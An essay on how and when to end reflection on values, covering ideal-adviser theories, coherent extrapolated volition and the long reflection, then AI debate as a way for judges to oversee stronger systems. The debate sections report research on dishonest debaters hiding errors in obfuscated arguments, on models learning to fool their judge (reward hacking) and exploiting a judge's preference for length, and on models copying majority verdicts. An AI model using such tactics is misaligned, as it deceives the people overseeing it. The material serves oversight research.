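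When two people reach different results, Scanlon's questions help to find where their reasoning diverged. For example, a clinician and a patient might disagree about whether a hospital may search the belongings of someone who has used drugs on the ward. The clinician may have started from a case in which a nurse was hurt, and the patient from one in which a search drove someone to leave before finishing treatment. Each can then test their principles against the other's case.

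If both change their views, neither had reached a lasting equilibrium. If neither does, each has a somewhat better reason to act on their own view in matters they can decide alone. The hospital still needs a single policy on searches, and their having finished reflecting doesn't settle what it should be.

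## Ending reflection on one's own values

Some people would rather act on what they would value after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and unlimited time, than on an equilibrium reached in a few weeks of thought. That makes sense only if the reflection would end, and in roughly the same place however they went about it.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers first used ideal reflection to define what is right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake and is consistent, but is otherwise an ordinary person.

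Richard Brandt applied a similar test to a person's own desires in 1979. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive the person repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Peter Railton's 1986 version depends on what a fully informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

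On these theories, reflection ends when the adviser knows everything relevant to the choice. Several critics have argued that even then there may be no single verdict.

One difficulty is the order in which the adviser learns things. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers an adviser who has to live each possible life to know what it is like. If the adviser remembers the earlier lives, those memories affect how the later ones feel. Someone who has spent forty years as a surgeon, for example, can't find out how a first day on the ward feels to a novice. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, the judgments made within the different lives may conflict, and the theory doesn't determine how to weigh them.

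The writer gwern, who sets out Sobel's argument in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that it works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard no ethical system could meet. That is a fair reply to a demand for perfect accuracy, but it doesn't solve the problem of order. If living the lives in a different order would reverse the adviser's recommendation, there may be no correct recommendation for the adviser to approximate.

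The way the facts are presented also matters. Velleman (1988) objected in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that a person can picture the same facts in many ways and be moved differently depending on how they picture them. A patient may want an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse it when told that 10% die. Brandt's instruction to picture the facts vividly doesn't help, because the patient can picture recovering and dying equally vividly.

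Connie Rosati doubted in 1995 that the adviser would still be the same person in any sense that matters. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone who hurts friends by freely pointing out their faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how the friends feel. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Rosati also argued that an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would need a character so changeable that it could not prefer either one.

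Norlin thinks she raised puzzles about such an adviser without showing that one is impossible. He adds that she might accept a weaker standard, on which people are fully informed once they know everything they are capable of knowing. This would keep the adviser closer to the actual person, but the end point could move, because education and practice change what someone is capable of knowing.

David Enoch raised a further objection in 2005 by asking why anyone would idealise at all. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery. Most ideal-adviser theorists hold that the adviser's verdict makes something good, so they can't defend a particular amount of information by saying that it makes the verdict more accurate. They therefore have no outside standard for deciding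 when the adviser knows enough.

### When the procedure shapes the result

Lukas Gloor, who doubts that there is a single true morality, divides any procedure for reflection into an environment and a strategy. The environment is what the person has available. His favourite is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser, conversations with simulated historical figures, and experiments on simulated copies of oneself. For example, a copy could be introduced to moral philosophy through different books or friends, to see whether it ended up with the same values. The strategy is how the person uses the environment, including when they stop.

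Strategies for reflecting on one's values range from open-minded, where a person tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions, to conservative, where they protect some convictions from the start. To reach an answer, a person has to become more conservative at some point. If there is a moral truth, the right moment is when the person can see it. Gloor argues that there is probably no such moment, because people can make an idea like "doing good impartially" precise in several equally defensible ways. He compares the idea to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter train for differently. Neither would learn from further study of fitness that the other had misunderstood it.

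He calls a person's values under-defined if nothing about their beliefs and psychology singles out one set of values as theirs. One symptom is that small changes to the procedure lead to different results, each of which the person would hold with confidence. Another is that the reflection never ends, because the person never stops feeling uncertain.

Suppose ten copies of someone reflect separately on whether to spend their savings on people alive today or on protecting future generations. If all ten make the same choice, the result probably doesn't depend much on the details of how they reflected. If five confidently choose one option and five confidently choose the other, the person's values on this question are under-defined. No single copy could discover this by reflecting for another thousand years, because each has already reached a stable view.

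The details of the environment could easily make such a difference. People may become lonely or strange if they reflect alone, or adopt the values of those around them if they reflect in company. Even an AI adviser that tries to be neutral has to choose its words and the order of its arguments. Gloor also notes that the outside world is paused during his retreat, so nobody is suffering while the person thinks. Someone who would otherwise have devoted their life to fighting poverty might never form that conviction in a place without poverty.

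Setting up the procedure therefore takes many judgment calls. Gloor asks why someone fit to make them isn't also fit to form some moral convictions now, especially as most people have thought more about right and wrong than about designing experiments on copies of themselves. The argument is strongest for familiar matters, such as whether to be kind to strangers, and weaker for questions where few people understand the options well, such as how to weigh the interests of people who don't exist yet. Gloor agrees that deferring to later reflection makes sense for those less familiar questions. He also notes that under-defined values are often harmless, because the open question may not affect the person's decisions.

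### Whether to defer to an ideal self

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of them would value it. This used to be Carlsmith's best guess about what value is. His doubts begin with how alien a fully informed self might be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. This other self can't explain the appeal to him, and it considers his preference for a world of happy puppies a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or simply gone wrong.

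Knowing in advance where a reflection leads doesn't settle whether to trust it. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or errors of logic, turns its readers into egoists. The altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. Whether ideal reflection includes reading it depends on whether we ask the altruist or the egoist they would become.

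A person could choose a procedure for reflecting on their values using the preferences they have now, but these may conflict or be mistaken, and a procedure built on them might never correct them. They could instead use the procedure their idealised self would choose, but they would first need a procedure to find out which one that is. The approval of the person a procedure produces isn't enough to justify it, because almost any process can reach a fixed point where the new self approves and asking them changes nothing. For example, a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

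A person can also always check further. If the standard is what ten copies of them would conclude after a thousand years, it is hard to justify stopping there rather than at a hundred copies and a billion years. Carlsmith concludes that nobody can go on forever trying to approximate the self they would become after more reflection. At some point, often in the present, they have to decide what to value. They can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but they decide how far to trust each one.

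The best argument for deferring is that it guards against current mistakes. Many intelligent and otherwise decent people once saw nothing wrong with slavery, and people today are probably making mistakes they would recognise after more thought. Carlsmith's view allows for such mistakes. If practically all the plausible idealised versions of a person reject something, that person is mistaken to do it, even if those versions disagree about much else.

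Some people go further and treat deferring to reflection as a safe bet. If different ways of reflecting would all lead to the same values, someone who sticks to their present convictions misses out on those values. If they would lead to different values, no result is better than another, and nothing is lost by deferring. Gloor objects that someone who already has firm convictions would be giving up a cause they care about for the partly arbitrary result of a procedure. Deferring is a good bet for someone who is undecided. For someone who isn't, it depends on how likely they think reflection is to change their mind, and on whether they would regard the change as a correction.

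#### Acting before the conversation ends

In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, Lenman (2015) allows people to act on the moral standards they already have, such as not tolerating cruelty to children, while they are still reflecting. He sees moral inquiry as a long conversation about the standards people could share, in which the better judgments are those that remain stable under scrutiny. He expects that the conversation will never reach an ideal equilibrium, and suggests that perhaps it shouldn't, because reflecting is itself a central human good.

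Lenman separates good changes of mind from bad ones by looking at what the person has started or stopped paying attention to. In his example, a 13-year-old enjoys bullying a classmate because he finds the boy's reactions funny. Two years later he has noticed how much distress he caused and thinks this matters more. The same test could help the altruist with the novel. If readers become egoists because they see for the first time how much they have neglected their own lives, they may have learned something from it. If they simply stop noticing other people, it has probably made them worse.

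Lenman accepts that nobody can apply this test without relying on moral views they already hold. The test is therefore little use for settling disputes between people who disagree about what deserves attention. But it gives a person some way to judge a change in their values without first having a complete theory of value or guessing where their reflection would end. It also explains why he refuses to make coherence the only aim, since a person could become perfectly coherent by becoming someone they now despise.

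### Coherent extrapolated volition

A society faces the same problem on a larger scale, and a powerful AI might make that society's mistakes permanent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Under this proposal, the AI should act only where the results are clear enough and people's wishes agree.

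In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Most people would say Fred wants box B. Predicting what Fred, after years of education, would want from an AI is much harder, and Yudkowsky suggested three quantities for judging how far to trust the prediction.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread** | How unpredictable the person's wish is | There is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow |
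| **Muddle** | How far the person's wishes defeat each other | Fred will complain if he gets a banana and complain if he doesn't |
| **Distance** | How hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now | Fred finds his own predicted wish incomprehensible |

If one person's wish has a large spread, their reflection could go several ways, as with the ten copies who divide evenly. Coherence is agreement between different people's extrapolated wishes, and it depends on how strong the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

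The original proposal also set a lower standard for preventing things than for bringing them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a newly built AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

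An advantage of this stopping rule is that people can act on one question before they have finished reflecting on all the others. But holding back can do harm. An AI that does nothing about a disease because people's extrapolated wishes about medicine have too much spread leaves people to die of it. An 80% threshold in a citizens' assembly can also do harm by blocking action.

Within two days, Yudkowsky worried that if change required broad agreement, people might never replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He therefore made the rules on agreement and influence optional parts of the starting design, which was mainly meant to find out what process people would want instead. His later statements still restrict the AI to points of agreement. The Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts,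 and should keep acceptable options open where reflection could lead to several different conclusions. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he limits the AI to what most existing people would predictably want in common, and recommends the plan only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

#### Checking the result in advance

Yudkowsky also considered having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no before the AI acted. But even a good future would probably contain something that horrifies people today. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it over marriages between black and white people. Without a judge, though, nobody would catch an error in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky left open whether a judge would be necessary.

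A person reflecting on their own values has a milder form of this problem. They can't learn much if they reject every conclusion that shocks them now, but if they accept every conclusion their procedure produces, they can't notice when it has gone wrong. They can at least take smaller steps and ask whether each new view would have made sense to them when they held the previous one, though a series of small steps can still lead to terrible values.

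#### Criticisms

The proposal's two main demands, coherence and extrapolation, are hard to satisfy together. According to *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, people's ideas of who they wish they were differ widely, so their wishes become harder to combine the further anyone extrapolates them. One reader suggested reversing the order by first finding what humanity wants in common now and then extrapolating that. This would probably make agreement easier to find but would also give extra weight to errors that nearly everyone shares today.

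Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt objected in 2012 to relying on extrapolation at all. They proposed combining people's actual values into a new whole that those people could recognise and accept. This keeps distance low but loses much of the protection that extrapolation offers against people's present mistakes.

Sobel's and Carlsmith's arguments also apply, since the AI would have to decide in what order people learn things and which of their traits to strengthen. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting designs might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as the world was a nice place to live. That is reasonable if the differences are small, but people who disagree about what makes a world nice could also disagree about whether the differences are small.

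### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who study humanity's long-term future, have suggested that people do the reflecting themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes a plan in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, then spends a period called the long reflection thinking about what kind of future would be best, and only then sets out to achieve it.

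Ord ultimately wants reflection to reach a final answer. This might be the moral truth, if there is one, or otherwise the answer people would converge on through ideal reflection. If reason cannot resolve some disagreements, he would look for the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

Ord thinks people need to be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming for before each step they might be unable to reverse, but they don't have to finish reflecting before doing anything else. This is more useful than a single finishing date because the required confidence can depend on the decision. A society could experiment with new kinds of school long before it had settled whether to redesign human nature. But Ord doesn't say how much confidence is enough or how to measure it, and people who are eager to act will probably be the first to think they have enough.

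MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it would be worth spending many centuries reflecting on values before settling other star systems or making one set of values permanent. He thought this was unlikely to happen in full and treated it as an ideal to approximate.

#### Objections

A long delay could do serious harm, depending on what has to wait. People would die if a cure for a disease were held up, but those alive now would lose very little by waiting to settle distant galaxies. Defenders of a long delay can reply that a few centuries are short compared with a future that might last billions of years.

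The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the larger problem is enforcement. Many irreversible changes come from millions of small choices that add up over decades. He wrote that preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government, with far more control over people's lives than preventing nuclear war would require. Whoever ran that government would also have a motive to say that the reflection wasn't over.

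MacAskill called a version of this difficulty the lock-in paradox. To keep one set of values from becoming permanent, a society may have to make some institutions permanent, such as protections for free speech and for people's right to leave. These institutions would influence the reflection they were meant to protect. They could still be worth having, because a society that lets people criticise its rules is more likely to find out when they are wrong.

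There is also no agreed endpoint for reflection. If Gloor is right about under-defined values, careful people might still disagree after ten thousand years, and another ten thousand wouldn't help. A society that had waited for convergence would then have lost out by waiting and would still need another way to decide.

#### From convergence to keeping options open

MacAskill's more recent work relies less on everyone reaching the same view. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that even in favourable conditions, people probably won't all adopt the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They see more hope in compromise, where groups with different values each get much of what matters most to them. Such bargains can go badly, for instance if some groups gain by threatening to do what others most hate.

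In 2026 MacAskill used "viatopia" to mean a society on course for an extremely good future, even if its members don't yet know what that future is. It would probably have a low risk of catastrophe, preserve many moral outlooks, and make major decisions thoughtfully while other options remain open. A long reflection would be one way to create such a society. The society could check some of these conditions during its reflection without knowing when the reflection would end, for example by asking whether the people in charge could still lose power.

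## Deciding when a debate between AI systems has gone far enough

People who use an AI adviser to help them reflect may not notice when it misleads them, especially if it knows far more than they do. In debate, a second AI system tries to win by exposing the first one's mistakes, and a judge decides between them. The judge may never hear the decisive objection if the debate stops too early, but may lose track or give in to the more persuasive side if it runs too long.

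### Why the true answer should win

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two systems take turns making a limited number of short statements. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose one system, Alice, says that a drug is safe for a patient, and the other, Bob, says that it isn't. Bob has time for one objection and Alice for one reply, which the judge checks against the patient's records.

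| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| **Her kidneys are too weak** | Last week's blood test was normal | Alice |
| **Her kidneys are too weak** | The dose is small | Bob |
| **It reacts with her other medicine** | She stopped taking that in May | Alice |
| **It reacts with her other medicine** | The reaction is rare | Bob |

Alice has a winning reply to each objection, so Bob loses whichever he chooses. If the patient were still taking the other medicine, Alice would have no winning reply to the second objection, and Bob would raise it and win. In both cases the true answer wins if both sides argue as well as possible, and the judge hears only one of the four possible exchanges. If a debate has ten statements with ten options for each, the judge still hears only one of ten billion possible debates.

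In this example, a judge who stopped listening after Bob's objection would probably side with him, even though Alice is right. The debate therefore has to continue until it reaches a claim the judge can check without help from either side.

A debate can reach a claim the judge can check in only a few steps. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, are debating how many there are up to about a million. Alice states the total and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

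More generally, they proved that a judge who can make only quick checks could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. Without a second system to point out flaws, the judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge checks the last claim correctly.

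#### Two ways to tell that a debate was too short

Some questions take more statements to settle than the debate's limit allows. Irving and colleagues would let one debater, Alice, argue that a question can't be settled in, say, 100 statements. She then tries to delay a decision while her opponent, Bob, tries to force one. If Bob fails, Alice has shown that the debate is too short, and the judge can record the question as unresolved instead of guessing. The developers would notice if the systems pleaded ignorance all the time. They might not notice if Alice failed to plead ignorance when she should have and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out.

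The organiser can also ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If it still swings near the end, the debate isn't working. Like other tests of stability, this one can mislead, since the judge's opinion may be steady because neither debater can find a real flaw.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

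Their simplest example is a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater says it has no factors other than 1 and itself, and splits this into two claims: it has none below a certain point and none above it. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but can't tell which. Finding out would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

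More rounds of debate don't help if the honest debater can only guess where the error is. If an argument has 1,024 steps, one of them wrong, and the honest debater guesses which half of the remaining steps to examine in each round, then 128 steps remain after three rounds. There is a one in eight chance that they include the wrong step, but they may be too many for the judge to check. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check, but the chance that it is the wrong one is 1 in 1,024, so the judge will almost certainly be checking a step that is true.

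Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring trick would fool anyone in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on such a hard problem. They worry more about the physics arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would be true about half the time if their answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats this many times. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal which ones are.

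Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In two honest physics arguments, the debaters had written out around 30 steps and were less than halfway through. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Small differences in confidence matter over that many steps. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 74% chance, but at 96% per step it has only 29%.

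Researchers added a stopping rule to AI debates to prevent a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue, and the debate ends if neither would. But an honest debater who can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument has little reason to give up points. The debate can therefore end with a false conclusion unrefuted.

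Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would probably find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They thought this might limit amplification as well as debate.

### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that favours robust arguments. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator.

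1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. She divides that subclaim in turn, and they repeat the process for a set number of levels, until they reach a claim that a human can judge directly.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. At each level before the last, the check is whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one, and at the last level the check is the human's verdict.

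Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, he can give each a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

Bob could use the same method against a true argument, however, by doubting every part of it slightly. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates for its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ρ-stability (ρ is the Greek letter rho), and it has nothing to do with whether answers change between rounds. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

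chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means a robust argument. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when 40 out of 60 did. Errors would have to overturn at least ten of those 40 results to remove the majority. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong results is 0.4, so the chance of ten or more is at most 0.4/10, or 4%. That is four times the 1% chance of error in a single result, so ρ is 4.

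By comparison, an argument might be a chain of 40 steps that all have to be right. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the chain has a 40% chance of breaking, so ρ is 40, the highest possible value for an argument with 40 parts.

| Largest chance that any one part is wrong | Largest chance that the majority of studies disappears | Largest chance that the chain breaks |
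|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1% | 4% | 40% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 100% |

If Bob lowers every step of the chain from 100% to 97.5%, he can reject the conclusion completely without being far off on any step. The same doubts about the studies could lower confidence in the conclusion by at most 10 points.

The number of debates needed for training also depends on ρ. With five levels and a ρ of 4, getting a useful signal takes about 1,000 debates (roughly 4⁵). If Bob instead had to search at random through five levels of ten subclaims each, it would take about 100,000 debates.

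The protocol rejects fragile true arguments along with obfuscated false ones because it can't tell them apart. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write those parts in the proof-checking language Lean. The computation Bob needs also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a level, so Alice would have to put 40 studies into a few groups. The guarantee covers only average rewards over many questions, so the verdict on any one of them could still be wrong.

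An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability in terms of each subclaim's overall probability instead of conditional probabilities.

When deciding whether an argument has had enough scrutiny, it helps to ask how many of its parts would have to fail for the conclusion to fail. If one failed part is enough to undermine it, a few rounds of debate without a successful objection are weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

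### Whether longer debates help the judge

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters argued for different digits and took turns revealing single pixels to an AI judge that couldn't see the picture. The judge was right 85.2% of the time with four pixels in total and 88.9% with six, compared with 48.2% and 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. A longer debate helped here, but the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels.

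Arguments in words proved harder to judge. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that seeing arguments did not significantly change how often human judges were right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had better results with strong human debaters but not with the language model GPT-4, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

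*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. The accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly after the second round, apparently because the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions, accuracy rose with more rounds, so the best length depends on the format even for the same judge.

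The most recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In that study, 507 participants judged claims about little-known science and technology, and about half began with a false belief. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. Debate made judges more accurate, but consultancy didn't (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When people who had read a debate then discussed it in small groups, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. A vote weighted by confidence was slightly more accurate, at 65.3%. Every debate was the same length, so the experiment can't show whether a fourth statement would have helped.

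AI judges had mixed results in the same study. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied debate length while training the debaters. One debater, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, the other, Bob, criticised her solution, and in some runs Alice also wrote a rebuttal. A weaker model judged the debate. In early tests the rebuttal did not help with the standard judge. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the rebuttal made its verdicts more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate. That fits the theory, since a judge that can check less needs the debaters to narrow the question further. But Alice's rebuttals were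 full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, so better arguments may not fully explain the improvement.

Without a word limit on each statement, Bob learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake.

These results don't establish how many rounds are enough in general. An organiser can find a suitable number for a particular judge by running debates of different lengths on questions with known answers, and should repeat the test when the debaters change. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

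#### Asking the debaters or the judge

Under the original proposal, a debate ends when one side expects to lose and resigns. That requires debaters who know when they are losing, and debaters who grow more confident as they argue will rarely resign. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked models at several points in a debate how likely they were to win. Since one side has to lose, the two sides' estimates should average 50%. In 28 four-round debates, the average began at 49.7%, rose to 52.1% after the first rebuttal and reached 58.6% by the closing statements. In the main experiments, which included more models, it started at 72.9%.

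The judge's confidence is a somewhat better guide. Human judges of the Claude debates were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. But only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a rule that stopped debates at this threshold would leave most questions open and still settle some incorrectly.

#### When to stop training

Developers also have to decide when to stop training the debaters. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model without a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its score from the judge kept rising because it had learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so the exact stopping point matters less if the training method keeps accuracy near its peak.

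A steady win rate between the current Alice and Bob doesn't show that training has settled, because both may be changing at the same speed. An expert panel's totals can likewise stay constant while its members change sides. The researchers therefore also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of the training, neither side was clearly improving any more, and there was no sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

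### Debates among several language models

In the other kind of AI "debate", several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. No judge has to be persuaded, so deciding when to stop is mostly a practical trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the discussion itself often adds nothing. In their model, each participant's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The participant draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a matching ball for each answer it hears and one for its own.

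Suppose five models each start with an urn of ten balls, six of which stand for the right answer. On average, three of the five models give that answer in the first round. Each urn then gains five balls, so the expected share of right answers is (6 + 3)/15, still 60%. Five right answers would raise the share to 73%, and only one would lower it to 47%. As the urns fill up, each new round matters less and the beliefs settle. Where they settle depends on the early draws, and on average the models are no more likely to be right than at the start.

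A vote before any discussion helps because it cancels out some individual errors. Five independent models that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. Under the urn model, one round of discussion before the vote lowers this slightly to 67.5%, because the models then tend to make the same mistakes.

Choi and colleagues also tested two small models from 2024 on seven sets of questions, using five copies of each model. The table shows average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

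| Model | One copy alone | Vote without debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B** | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage over a two-round debate comes almost entirely from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that test, both score about 73%, and a five-round debate still does worse, at 71%.

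The urn model assumes that participants count answers and ignore the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both this model and a proof by Hu and others that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Debate can also avoid the urn result by giving more weight to confident answers. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), this produces an expected gain if confident answers are more likely to be right. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy and unanimity among three debating models rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off, so the main experiment used four rounds.

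#### Stopping when the answers settle

Most debates between AI models run for a fixed number of rounds, including all those that *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reviews. The paper instead adapts a sequential test by the statistician Abraham Wald. Researchers use this kind of test to decide whether a clinical trial can end early. After each round of debate, the test uses a score of the models' consensus to determine whether another round is needed.

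*SMADE-IE* (2026) stops a debate when the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be better than its rivals, or when the estimated probabilities of the answers have hardly changed since the previous round. The second condition is useful when two answers are so similar that neither will ever become the clear leader. However, the system also gives less and less weight to arguments that have been attacked repeatedly, so its estimates settle partly by design. It can detect when its present arguments have stopped changing the estimates, but new evidence could still change the answer.

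A third method, in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), keeps a set of plausible answers, calibrated to contain the right one about 95% of the time, and stops the debate when only one answer is left. On physics questions, 47.8% of the sets had a single answer before any debate and 87.2% did after three rounds. On engineering questions, only 52.6% ever reached a single answer. The 95% is an average over all the sets, so those with a single answer may be wrong more often than 5% of the time. Even so, a rule that can leave nearly half of the engineering questions open seems safer than one that waits for the models to agree, because they agree so easily.

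#### Agreement that models copy from each other

*MADIAVE* (2025) found that models often reach consensus after one or two rounds, sometimes on a wrong answer. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces with usable answers throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round of debate, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When models changed their verdicts, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority they had seen.

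Shu then removed parts of the debate to see what caused the agreement.

| What the models saw before answering again | Share of the rise in unanimity that still occurred |
|---|---|
| **Nothing from the other models** | 79.6% |
| **Random verdicts with stock reasons** | 69% |
| **The others' real verdicts without reasons** | 91.5% |

Most of the agreement therefore appeared when the models reconsidered alone, much as people in a deliberative poll's control group gave more similar answers the second time. The models also followed majorities that carried no information. When they saw random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes were towards the random majority. Showing them the real reasons along with the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points over showing the verdicts alone.

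The loss of disagreement did harm even though accuracy barely changed. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on about two-thirds of the verdicts that the panel got wrong, which could have alerted a user to check them. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running part of the tests on the code. This corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 substitutions before the debate and in none after it. The figures may understate the problem for hard cases, because Shu had to leave out the pieces of code on which the models failed to give usable answers, and these were mostly ones they disagreed about.

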